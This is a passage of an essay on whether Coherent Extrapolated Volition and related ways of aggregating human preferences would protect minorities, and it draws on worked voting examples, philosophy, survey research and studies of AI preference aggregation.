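A group of 100 people can illustrate the dilemma, with the strength of each wish measured from 0 to 1, as before. In one case, 99 of them would mildly like to harm the hundredth, with strength 0.02 each, and the victim objects with strength 1. In another, the AI could lengthen everyone's life. Ninety-nine people want this with strength 1, and one person, who thinks that death is good for people, objects with strength 1.

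A majority vote approves both proposals by 99 to 1, and a unanimity rule blocks both. If the AI adds up the strength of the wishes on each side, both pass, the harm by 1.98 to 1 and longer life by 99 to 1. If it also counts opposition three times, as a rough version of the 2004 rule that blocking should be easier than creating, the victim's objection stops the harm by 3 to 1.98, while longer life still passes by 99 to 3.

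| Rule | Harm, wanted at 0.02 each | Harm, wanted at 0.04 each | Longer life, wanted at 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Passes, 99 to 1 | Passes, 99 to 1 | Passes, 99 to 1 |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Added strength | Passes, 1.98 to 1 | Passes, 3.96 to 1 | Passes, 99 to 1 |
| Added strength, opposition counted three times | Fails, 1.98 to 3 | Passes, 3.96 to 3 | Passes, 99 to 3 |

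Triple counting gets both cases right only because the wish to harm is so weak. If it exceeds about 0.03 per person, the 99 outweigh the victim, so a slight preference for the harm would be enough, even without hatred.

The protection also depends on the minority's share of the population. If 80 people want to disenfranchise 20 who object at full strength, plain addition protects the 20 until the majority's average strength passes 0.25, and triple counting protects them until it passes 0.75. Triple counting protects a single victim among eight billion people only until everyone else's average strength passes about four ten-billionths. To block wishes of strength 0.02 in that case, the AI would have to count opposition 160 million times. With a multiplier that large, fifty people who thought death was good could deny longer life to everyone else. No single multiplier therefore resolves the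 dilemma of 2012 at the scale of humanity.

On this scale, an objection never counts for more than 1, however terrible the harm. The AI probably needs a cap like this, because without one it might have to serve a *utility monster*, a being whose satisfactions are so intense that an AI adding up everyone's satisfactions would give it everything. But the same cap allows a large enough crowd to outweigh any individual. LessWrong contributors had long debated whether it is worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Anyone who simply adds up the suffering has to choose the torture, and one participant in 2012 strongly suspected that he would be among the people tortured.

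Even where the table shows that the proposal to harm the victim fails, the victim may not be safe. The AI will not inflict the harm itself, but it might not stop the 99 from inflicting it. Suppose the AI treats protecting the victim as a separate proposal. The victim wants protection with strength 1, and the 99 oppose it with a combined strength of 1.98, which triple counting raises to 5.94, so protection fails too. It would pass only if each of the 99 wanted the harm with a strength below about 0.0034. Between that figure and 0.03, the AI would neither inflict the harm nor stop the 99 from doing so.

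The 2004 rules might protect the victim, because they require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The AI could treat the harm as the proposal that needs support, whoever carries it out, and treat protection as blocking that proposal. The victim would then win by 3 to 1.98. But the 99 could say that they are blocking the AI's interference in their affairs. The AI could not tell which description is correct from the strength of people's wishes. The programmers, or someone else, would have to decide beforehand that harming a person always needs more justification than preventing the harm, and that decision would already give the victim part of a right.

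### When a small group could be decisive

Arbital is more hopeful about small groups. It argues that vegans and animal-rights activists need not seize control of CEV to protect animals, because even a small part of the population that strongly opposed cruelty "should be decisive". This assumes that most other people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed. If the strengths of people's preferences are simply added up, five advocates with the maximum strength of 1 in a population of 100 would outweigh the other 95 if those 95 wanted the cruelty with an average strength below about 0.05.

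That is plausible for animals. People who eat meat mostly want the meal, and would lose little if an AI could produce the same meal without an animal. But a persecuted minority may face external preferences, which the AI can't satisfy with a substitute. People who object to a group's religion, or to whom its members marry, want the group to change, and some want this very much.

Arbital itself describes a case in which the minority loses. In it, 90% of humanity would like to create artificial people and hurt them, and would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that even a strong vote by the other 10% could not prevent it. If votes are simply added up by strength, ten people with a full strength of 1 lose to ninety whose average strength is only slightly above 0.11. This minority might be about as large as the animal advocates and feel about as strongly, but it loses because the majority wants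 more strongly to do the harm, which the minority cannot control.

To win on one question, a minority may have to give up influence over others. Arbital draws on Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, in which imaginary delegates have limited influence and can use much of it on the questions they care about most. (Some bargaining rules for such a parliament could give great power to people who want to do harm.) People who wanted to protect animals might have to use some of their negotiating strength to do so, which Arbital considers reasonable. It seems less reasonable when people have to bargain for their own safety. A woman whose neighbours want her gone would have to use much of her influence just to be allowed to stay, and would have little left for the other decisions that shape her life. If she had a right to stay, she could use all of her influence on those decisions, as her neighbours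 can because nobody threatens them.

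## Would wishes to harm or control others survive extrapolation?

The woman whose neighbours want her gone has to bargain for her safety only if they would still want her gone after extrapolation. If knowing more and thinking longer removed that wish, an equal say would be enough to protect her. Yudkowsky hoped for something like this, writing that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature", but he immediately added that he was not sure about this part.

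### What extrapolation might remove

Fred plans to kill Steve and can offer a respectable reason, but his wish would not survive extrapolation because he already disapproves of the hatred behind it. Yudkowsky thought that much human conflict might also disappear under extrapolation. People disagree because they guess differently about facts, because they reason badly, because they act on impulses that would matter less to the people they wish they were, or because of decisions that they would not want their own volition to include. His definition of extrapolated volition has a phrase that addresses each of these causes.

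Extrapolation can most easily remove wishes that rest on false beliefs. Many people who would convert their neighbours by force want to save them from hell, and would lose that reason if they learned that there was no hell. In the LessWrong discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one contributor denied that all human values would converge on reflection. Another replied that the CEVs of a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian, for whom only pleasure matters, would probably not disagree, because Catholicism is false and a mind can keep believing it only by avoiding certain simple, true thoughts. This is a confident claim about a religion with over a billion members, and even if it is right, it covers only the wishes that depend on the belief. A man who wants his daughters to obey him because he thinks God requires it may still want this after losing his faith, because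 he likes being obeyed.

Yudkowsky answered people who thought the rest of humanity too rotten to extrapolate by saying that they must be comparing it with some better ideal, and that this ideal came from a human mind. Extrapolation is his attempt to draw out that ideal. His answer shows that humans have ideals, but not that those ideals are kind to everyone. A bigot's ideal humanity may include fewer of the people he despises.

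In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that saying people have a reason to spare a stranger means that all fully rational people would want them to. He takes the agreement that moral argument sometimes produces as a sign that such convergence is possible. David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith had not given good grounds for expecting it. Even if Smith is right, CEV could rely on this convergence only if its procedure made the particular people it extrapolates fully rational in his sense. Someone who still wanted to persecute others after extrapolation would be just as dangerous if they fell short of that standard.

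Moral views have improved a great deal, which offers some encouragement. Yudkowsky found it chilling how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that this trend would continue by itself. They suggest that liberal values may have spread through historical luck, because they suited industrial economies, or because countries and churches faced pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

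They also point out that societies gave up much of their cruelty because the people they mistreated protested, went on strike and built movements. A persecutor who reflects alone meets no such resistance. Extrapolating people as if they "had grown up farther together" might provide it, but only if the simulated history includes the victims and lets them resist. An AI that extrapolated a small group growing up only with each other would leave out the people with the most reason to object.

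### Do hatreds cancel?

In Yudkowsky's comparison with a laser, goodwill adds up while hatreds cancel. But two peoples who hate each other do not strictly have opposite wishes, because an AI could satisfy both by harming both. Each people's objection to being harmed prevents this, because each is large enough for its objection to count.

Suppose that 100 people belong to four groups of 24 and one group of 4. Each person's wish to harm any other group has strength 0.2, and their objection to harming their own group has strength 1. If the AI adds up the strengths, a proposal to harm one of the large groups fails, because its 76 supporters have a combined strength of 15.2 and the group's 24 members have a combined strength of 24. The proposal to harm the small group passes, with 96 supporters at a combined strength of 19.2 against an objection of 4. Only the smallest group is harmed, although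 everyone is equally hostile to the other groups. This proposal would still pass if the AI gave objections triple weight.

Goodwill does have an advantage, however, because a person who wants nobody harmed helps to protect every group, while hatred of one group adds nothing to the support for harming another. If 20 people from the large groups gave up their hatred and opposed all such harm with strength 1, the small group would have 24 people on its side and 76 against it. It would then be as safe as one of the large groups was before, and would stay protected until the average strength of the remaining hatred passed about 0.32. A small number of such people can therefore protect a minority from widespread dislike, but not from widespread and passionate hatred.

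People learn whom to dislike from one another, so their extrapolated volitions could all pick the same victim. The optimist of 2012 thought this very unlikely, and it would be if people formed their dislikes independently. But Jews and Roma have met hostility in many countries from people who agreed on little else. Growing up farther together could spread a prejudice as well as cure one. Yudkowsky allows the AI to leave out social influences that people judge not worth extrapolating, and gives the example of a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. This would exclude a prejudice only if people judged it not worth extrapolating.

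### If only a fifth of people are nice

Yudkowsky guessed that most people want to be better than they are, but called his own reasoning on this point worthless. He worried that a fifth of humanity could account for all the famous acts of kindness and that historians seldom interview the rest, so the historical record would look the same whether or not most people shared that goodness.

In the example above, a fifth of the population was enough to protect a small group, because that fifth's goodwill was at full strength and the others' hatred was weaker. Yudkowsky's selfish majority might not hate anyone, which would make a kind minority more effective, but only while that minority still had a say.

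If the result was terrible, the programmers could refuse to run it and extrapolate something else. Yudkowsky suggests an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of varied people who are all exceptionally nice. He would allow about three tries, because programmers who looked through sixteen solutions for a good one would be choosing the future to suit themselves. These substitutes might well treat minorities better than real people would. But the extrapolation base would include no living person, so all of humanity would be outsiders who depended on the kindness of imaginary people.

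### Choosing between the hatred and the wish to be rid of it

Extrapolation saves Steve only if the AI gives Fred's hope of being free of hatred priority over the hatred itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this kind of choice in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He imagines Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not. Most accounts of an idealized Harriet remove the sadistic desire and keep her wish not to have it. Carlsmith asks why, since both are desires and it isn't obvious that a desire about another desire should override it.

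The priority suits Steve and the co-worker, but it can work against a victim. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and he thinks less of himself for it. If Huck had been more the person he wished he was, he might have handed Jim back. Knowing more would probably save Jim, because Huck's conscience relies on false beliefs about slavery and damnation. But the AI would have to give Huck this knowledge before it strengthened his conscience at the expense of his sympathy.

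Fred's horror at his plan, once his hatred has faded, is weak evidence that the change improved him. If someone had removed his scruples instead, he might be just as appalled at his former squeamishness. Carlsmith argues that this kind of self-approval is too easy to produce, since a brainwasher who turned a person into a paperclip maximizer could also make the victim regard the process as seeing the light.

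Extrapolation needs some way to tell an improvement from a corruption, and Carlsmith considers three. The AI might give everyone full information, but facts alone do not determine how a person should settle a conflict between two things they value for their own sake. It might let people's present attitudes decide how they should reflect, but some people would choose a form of reflection that protected their present errors. Or it might use the method that each person would choose after reflecting properly, which is circular. Yudkowsky recognized this circularity in 2004 and replied that extrapolation has to start from the present self, although it can be repeated with the standards of the wiser self it has reached. This avoids the circle by fixing each person's starting point, but it also means that a persecutor's extrapolation starts from the standards of a persecutor.

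In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what idealizing is for. In his example, which Carlsmith borrows, people trust the person best placed to tell the time because there is a correct time, independent of anyone's opinion. If a thing is valuable only because an idealized person would want it, there is no such fact to justify choosing one set of ideal conditions over another. Sobel raised a different problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). An ideal adviser is supposed to know what every possible life is like from the inside, but someone who has experienced many lives can no longer experience one of them the way a person who has known no other life does.

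Sobel's objection matters to minorities because their persecutors would most need to understand what the minority's life is like. "Knew more" could mean that each persecutor has a vivid experience of that life, or only that he learns facts and statistics about it. The vivid experience would probably protect the victims better, but if Sobel is right, it also has limits. A man who had chosen his own way of life from many might learn every detail of a closed religious community and still not know what it is like to have grown up there.

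The order in which people learn things may matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel with no falsehoods or plain logical errors that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether an idealized version of himself would read it. He may see it as brainwashing before he reads it and as a more compelling vision of life afterwards. If early influences like this set the direction of later reflection, the process could have several stable end points, and a mild prejudice might disappear on one path but develop into a philosophy on another.

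Carlsmith thinks few of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to helium or to eating bricks, and some patterns might hold across most of them. A similarly modest hope for minorities could be that people's reflections might reach many different conclusions, but very few that involve persecution. That seems plausible to me only as a guess about human psychology, because nothing in the idea of reflection guarantees it.

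### Further reflection and further disagreement

The sceptic of 2012 thought it wishful to expect everyone to adopt the optimist's values, and asked which of those values humanity's CEV would overrule. Anyone who cannot name one of their own values that it would overrule is probably basing their prediction on what they would like to happen.

Yudkowsky had used this hope in a thought experiment. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and who ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence. He would refuse to make it obey the Qur'an, but they could ask him to include the whole world and, as only a quarter of it is Muslim, to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to accept Islam. Both sides could accept the same design because each expects extrapolation to bring the other to its view, although at least one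 of them is wrong.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that more reflection could make people disagree more. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may all be equally polite to their neighbours. Their ideologies affect how they vote more, and would most affect how they redesigned the universe if they had complete power, when one person's paradise would usually be hell for the others. CEV is close to that last case. Armstrong would prefer to find humanity's coherent volition first and then extrapolate it. This would bring everyday decency into the calculation early, but also everyday prejudice, before people had a chance to outgrow it.

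One respondent, writing as CEV's designer, answered that the AI would have people anticipate real consequences in concrete situations, so that abstract ideology would count only where it would guide them. He admitted that he had not formulated this when he made the original proposal, and that he was still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges. The change would help many minorities, because a man who favours expulsion in principle would have to picture a particular family leaving its house. It would protect them less from people who know their victims well and still want them gone.

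MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people's views may move further apart the longer they reflect, just as two people who start walking from the same place are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People now agree about health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and they may stop agreeing once everyone has plenty of them. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences were best and which kinds of brain produced them most efficiently. People may find objective moral truths, if there are any, too strange to act on, and without such truths only people's own starting points could draw them together.

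These arguments count against the hope that everyone will eventually want the same future, but minorities need much less agreement than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold. People could disagree forever about the best kinds of experience and still all leave the Roma alone. The essay therefore gives minorities a reason not to rely on convergence, but it doesn't show that many people would remain cruel.

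In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith calls robust convergence among humans a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and a convenient one. One reader replied, in a comment headed *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, that people don't have hidden true values waiting to be discovered. Anyone who extracts values from a person has to choose, for example, what to do when the person says different things at different times. If a man helps his foreign neighbour on Monday and signs a petition to deport her on Tuesday, the designers' choice may decide whether his volition includes the wish to help her or the wish to deport her.

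Others in the discussion disagreed about what makes people decent now. One held that most people care about each other's preferences for their own sake, but accepted that Bob might be as unhappy in a universe designed by Alice as in one full of paperclips. His opponent thought people were mostly selfish and obeyed laws and kept promises largely because it benefited them. If the opponent is right, people's good behaviour now is poor evidence of what they would ask of an AI that could give them anything. About two years after the essay appeared, another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky was wrong to think humans are similar enough to reach the same morality. Someone asked whether Yudkowsky had ever claimed this, since the AI he described would shut down if it found no coherence.

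### Compromise without convergence

Bargaining might protect some people whom reflection would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that groups with different moral views could gain enormously from trade. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, the few who do care could get them better treatment by offering little in return. Trade is harder when two groups want incompatible things from the same resources. In one of their examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but follow different gods, and each would find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with the other. A deal is even harder to reach when someone wants another person to change religion.

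Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. The same tactic would work on anyone who cared about a despised minority, and the minority would suffer if the threat failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even a small risk of people carrying out such threats could remove much of the value of a future built on trade.

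Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind-led paper *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), reject the search for a common goal. They cite Yudkowsky's essay when describing the view that everyone's better self would endorse some hidden objective and that all disagreement is misunderstanding. They hold that societies contain conflicts that nobody can argue away, and remain stable because they have ways of resolving them. Norms, backed by approval and disapproval, guide how people behave toward strangers whose values they do not share. Trying to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

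This reading of CEV is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent and forbids the AI to force an answer. But the account explains how a minority can live safely among people who dislike it, and why extrapolation might endanger that minority. A hostile neighbour may leave a family alone because other people would condemn him or the police would come. If the AI asks only what he would want, it may record his hostility and miss what restrains him. Norms do not always protect the family, though, and Leibo and colleagues note that they can also keep bad behaviour in place.

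Some of the restraint may be part of what people value. In a later essay, Carlsmith stresses that human values include tolerance and pluralism, which concern how to treat people whose values differ from one's own. A believer who wants everyone to share his faith may also think it wrong to force them. Extrapolation could strengthen either conviction, and his neighbours' safety would depend on which one he was more willing to give up.

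## What do studies of real people show about regard for strangers and minorities?

Nobody has observed an extrapolated volition, so no experiment can settle which of his two convictions the believer would give up. Researchers can measure what people want now, and sometimes how their wishes change after they learn more, discuss an issue or consider it from another viewpoint. A few of these changes resemble single steps of Yudkowsky's procedure, but they happen over a conversation or a weekend, while CEV would extrapolate through years of growth. The measurements are still useful because an imperfect extrapolation would stay close to people's present attitudes, and the first steps hint at the direction of the later ones.

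### What people give up for someone else

Psychologists use the term *social discounting* for the tendency to sacrifice less for people who are less close. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured how much money a person would forgo so that someone else received $75. In the usual version of the task, participants imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them and make a series of choices about, say, the second, the tenth and the hundredth. The amount they forgo falls along a hyperbola:

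*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *N* is the other person's place on the list, *v* is the amount a participant gives up for that person, *V* is the amount before any discount, and *k* measures how quickly generosity falls with distance. In a Chinese replication, *What Makes You Generous?*, the fitted *k* was 0.074 for participants raised in cities and 0.044 for those raised in the countryside. At those values, a city-raised participant would give up about 12% of *V* for the hundredth person, and a country-raised participant about 19%.

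The hundredth person is still somebody the participant might recognize in the street. Regard for people further out depends on the shape of the curve. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* reports that a hyperbola fitted Jones and Rachlin's data better than an exponential, which falls by a constant proportion at each step. If the city-raised curve continued to the eight-billionth person, each remote stranger would count for almost nothing, but everyone after the hundredth would together count for more than eight times as much as the first hundred. On an exponential curve with the same constant, they would together count for less than a thousandth as much as the first hundred. Nobody has tested either curve anywhere near that far. If the hyperbola did hold, real people would fall between the two kinds of insider in the earlier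 calculation, those who care about each outsider separately and those with one fixed regard for all outsiders.

Even the decline in generosity with social distance may not be universal. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, looked at 43 groups of participants in earlier studies and found that 40 were American, university students or both. They then ran the task with real stakes, worth between half a day's and a full day's wage, among 40 American undergraduates, 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia. The Americans gave less to people they were less close to. The villagers did not, although they gave less to people who needed it less. This is limited evidence of generosity to strangers, because the Bangladeshi villagers were not very generous to anyone and the main analysis went only as far as the twentieth-closest person.

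The experiments also give some guidance on choosing a trusted group. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, gave the task to 217 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others and to 58 who had not. Kidney donors, liver donors and humanitarian aid workers discounted distant people less than the comparison group did. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had a fitted discount rate roughly a quarter of the comparison group's. Heroic rescuers and bone marrow donors did not clearly differ from the comparison group.

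So people with unusual regard for strangers exist, and past sacrifices are one way to find them, though intuition may be a poor one. Rhoads and colleagues asked two further samples of about 200 American adults each what such altruists would be like, and neither sample predicted the traits that set them apart. The task also doesn't measure whether people would let strangers live as they choose, which is what a minority would most want to know about its guardians. A woman who gave her kidney to a stranger may still think that other strangers should not be allowed to marry as they please.

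Money may also be a poor guide to how people feel about causing harm. *Social discounting of pain* cites experiments in which participants accepted pain to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again, and even paid more to relieve another participant's pain than similar pain of their own. If people treated pain as they treat money, they would rather the stranger were hurt. The results are encouraging for outsiders whom nobody dislikes, but an anonymous person has no known religion or nationality for participants to object to.

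All of these tasks record people's present choices without extrapolating them. The results show what a group's derived respect might look like on the day the programmers switched the AI on.

### Friends, compatriots and everyone else

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) uses a different design to measure how people rank others when their own interests aren't involved. The 2020 Gallup World Poll put its questions to 63,788 people in 60 countries, which contain 85% of the world's population. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or its local equivalent, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their country, and the other might be a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone who shared their religion or ethnic background. In a further question, the two people were a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

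On average, people gave about 63% of the money to the closer person. If the value of money is logarithmic, the shares match the weights respondents give the two people, so a stranger counts for nearly 60% as much as someone closer. That is far more weight than outsiders get under the hundred-to-one ratio between colleagues and outsiders assumed for the ten insiders. About 26% of respondents always divided the money equally, while 17% gave the more distant person a fifth of it or less. Average shares for the more distant person ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Differences between countries explained only 8.4% of the variation, so neighbours in the same town may differ far more than the averages for two continents.

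In the survey, Cappelen and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents to divide the money as they thought morally right. This is a modest version of Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were, because it asks people to act on their ideals. The instruction lowered the share for the closer person by 0.6 percentage points. Most people who favour their own side seem to think that they should, and extrapolation cannot remove a preference by appealing to disapproval that people don't feel.

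The survey also gives little support to the idea that knowing more makes people impartial. Graduates gave more to the distant stranger than other people did in rich Western countries, but tended to give less in low- and middle-income countries. Graduates differ from other people in many ways, so the correlation does not show the effect of education itself, but a theory that knowledge widens sympathy would have to explain why the pattern reverses. The evidence for experience of democracy looks stronger. Within the same country, people who had lived under democracy for longer were more even-handed, although this result depended on how Cappelen and colleagues corrected answers that respondents or interviewers had apparently reversed.

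People also show partiality when their own resources are involved. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from December 2018 in which 18,411 people played a prisoner's dilemma. Each player had ten units of money, mostly hypothetical, and could keep them or give some to a partner, who would receive double the amount given. Players gave more to partners from their own country than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was much the same whether or not players expected their choices to become public.

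Romano and colleagues attributed this favouritism to a wish to help compatriots and found no comparable wish to harm foreigners. This is reassuring for outsiders, but the researchers warn that their game was not well suited to detecting a wish to harm, since players could withhold help but could not inflict a loss.

### How many people would keep a group away

Surveys about particular minorities come closer to measuring external preferences. Respondents to the World Values Survey see a list of groups and answer the question, "Could you please mention any that you would not like to have as neighbours?" King's College London's *Love thy neighbour?* (2023) compares the answers from 24 countries, surveyed between 2017 and 2022.

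| Country and survey year | Homosexuals | People of a different religion | Immigrants or foreign workers | People of a different race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2017/18 | 89% | 13% | 13% | 16% |
| Egypt, 2018 | 84% | 13% | 20% | 17% |
| South Korea, 2017/18 | 80% | 6% | 22% | 15% |
| Indonesia, 2018 | 74% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| China, 2018 | 72% | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Greece, 2017 | 33% | 22% | 26% | 24% |
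| Japan, 2019 | 27% | 19% | 30% | 15% |
| United States, 2017 | 13% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Brazil, 2018 | 7% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | 4% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

Hostility to one group does not reliably predict hostility to another. South Koreans object to gay neighbours about as often as Moroccans and Egyptians do, yet hardly any of them object to a neighbour of another religion. Among the countries with figures on religion, Iran had the highest share of people who objected to neighbours of a different religion, at 34%. Religious minorities could therefore often hope for an indifferent majority, but gay people in much of the world could not.

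Not wanting someone next door is much milder than wanting to harm them, and the question does not measure how strongly people feel. That is a serious gap if an AI weights wishes by strength when it adds them up, because a weak dislike shared by enough people can then outweigh a small group's objection.

These attitudes can change within a lifetime. In 1990, 31% of Britons said that they would not like homosexual neighbours, and in 2022 only 4% did. Part of the fall came from younger people replacing older ones, but the share also fell from 40% to 11% among people born before 1945. This generation is perhaps the closest thing in the surveys to people who "had grown up farther together", because they spent another three decades among neighbours, relatives and colleagues, some of whom had come out. However, the survivors are not quite the same people as the original group, and we cannot tell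 from the surveys what changed their attitudes.

Other attitudes hardened over the same period. The proportion of Britons who would not want a drug addict next door rose from 63% to 83%. In Canada, objections to neighbours with AIDS have risen in recent years, to about their 1990s level. Anyone who expects extrapolation to continue the British change in attitudes to gay people has to explain why it would not also make attitudes to addicts harsher.

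Wanting to govern how others live is more dangerous to a minority than wanting to avoid them. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* (2025) asked about the wish to govern others in 36 countries. It counted a respondent as a religious nationalist only if they held four views, listed in The Times of Israel's *73% believe country can be Jewish and democratic*: that the country's main religion is essential to national identity, that the country's leaders should share the respondent's beliefs, that the religion's sacred text should influence the law, and that the text should prevail when it conflicts with the will of the people.

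By this test, 9% of people in each of Israel, Greece and Turkey were religious nationalists, although the countries have Jewish, Orthodox Christian and Muslim majorities. Rates varied widely among Muslim-majority countries, as Indonesia and Bangladesh had the highest, according to Americans United's *Survey examines extent of religious nationalism worldwide*. Some of the four views had broader support individually than all four together. In most middle-income countries, Pew Research Center found that a majority wanted the main religion's text to have at least a fair amount of influence on national laws.

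Believers who want scripture to shape the law may have quite different laws in mind, such as alms for the poor or punishments for apostasy. The fourth view is the troubling one for CEV, because people who hold it have already said that other people's wishes should give way. A survey can count these people, but it cannot measure how many would still hold that view without their beliefs about God.

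### What discussion changes

A deliberative poll comes closer to extrapolation than an ordinary survey does. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. This gives participants a little more knowledge and time to think, and a little of the experience of growing up together.

In September 2019, 523 American voters met for a long weekend in Texas, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and colleagues report that the participants moved towards each other on the most divisive proposals. Republican support for one proposal, to force undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United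 States, fell from 79% to 40%.

A drop of that size after a few days shows that a harsh policy preference can be shallow. But every participant was a registered voter, so the immigrants whom the proposal would have sent away could not take part. As outsiders would under CEV(group), they had to rely on what insiders said about them to one another. A year later, participants still voted differently from the control group, but this is weaker evidence than a lasting change in their views of immigrants would be.

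A smaller experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), tested whether a conversation could lastingly change views of a minority. In South Florida, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters at home. In conversations of about ten minutes, they encouraged some voters to recall being judged for being different and to connect this with the lives of transgender people. They talked to the others about an unrelated subject. Prejudice fell in the first group, and the difference was still there three months later. These voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, and remained so after hearing arguments against the law.

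The canvassers were not neutral, and people who wanted to spread a prejudice could presumably use some of the same methods. In Carlsmith's terms, the experiment shows that one path of reflection leads to more tolerance, not that most paths do. It also suggests that vividly imagining a minority's life can protect the minority even when the facts in dispute stay the same, which is a reason to interpret "knew more" in its richer sense.

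### Choosing without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles are those people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they would occupy in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Laura Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant belonged to a group whose members harvested resources from land that varied in productivity, and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow when helping the group. The assistant could either raise the group's total by helping members already doing well or give priority to the worst-off.

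Participants who did not know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk accounted for this difference. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. When they later learned their position and could choose again, they were more likely to keep the principle they had chosen, even if changing it would have benefited them more.

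The veil hides people's own positions from them, whereas CEV's extrapolation gives them more knowledge, and each would know whether they belong to the majority. The experiment therefore supports adding a veil to CEV, which Yudkowsky's definition doesn't include. The experiment also concerns bad luck, which anyone can imagine suffering. The worst-off player has poor land, and no other player thinks it would be wrong for him to have better. A man who believes that heretics deserve punishment might choose to punish them with or without the veil, because he thinks he would deserve it too if he were a heretic.

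### Machines that pool preferences

An AI has to combine people's wishes as well as predict them. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) define the will of humanity as everyone's considered judgements about possible futures, represented as a table with a row for each person. They accept that turning the table into a decision needs a further rule, but they do not say which rule is right. Every member of a minority has a row, like every insider, but how much their judgements count depends on that rule.

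In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one such rule on real disagreements, using a system they call the "Habermas Machine". Members of a small group wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting procedure combined the predicted rankings to pick one. Members then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

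Across the project, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators. Groups were often less divided afterwards, and the successful statements included dissenting voices while respecting the majority's position. Predicting what a person would think of a text they have not read is a very short extrapolation, and the search for a statement everyone can accept resembles the search for coherence. But dissenters lost nothing if the statement went against them, because nobody acted on it. The participants were also British, one of the most tolerant populations in the table above.

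The commercial method of training language models has no such round of criticism. Developers ask raters to choose the better of two answers, fit a single scoring model to all the choices, and train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. If 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B, the scoring model gives A a higher score. A language model that was equally likely to give either answer before training will then favour A by odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. When β is 1, the odds are 4 to 1, and the model still gives the minority's answer a fifth of the time. When β is 0.1, the odds are about a million to one, and the model almost never gives it.

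Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to prevent this by identifying groups of raters with different preferences and training the model to satisfy the least satisfied group as much as possible. In their tests, the success rate for minority groups rose by more than 33% and majority groups did no worse. The groups disagreed about things like the tone and length of a text. Neither wanted anything done to the other, which makes it much easier to help one with little harm to the other.

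Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when raters have different preferences, the ordinary training method can, in the worst case, leave average satisfaction far below the best achievable level. A rival method comes closer to that level by looking for a policy that no other policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. It would still do nothing for the 20% in the example above, because answer A beats answer B by four to one, so the model would give A every time.

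## Should minority rights be fixed before the extrapolation begins?

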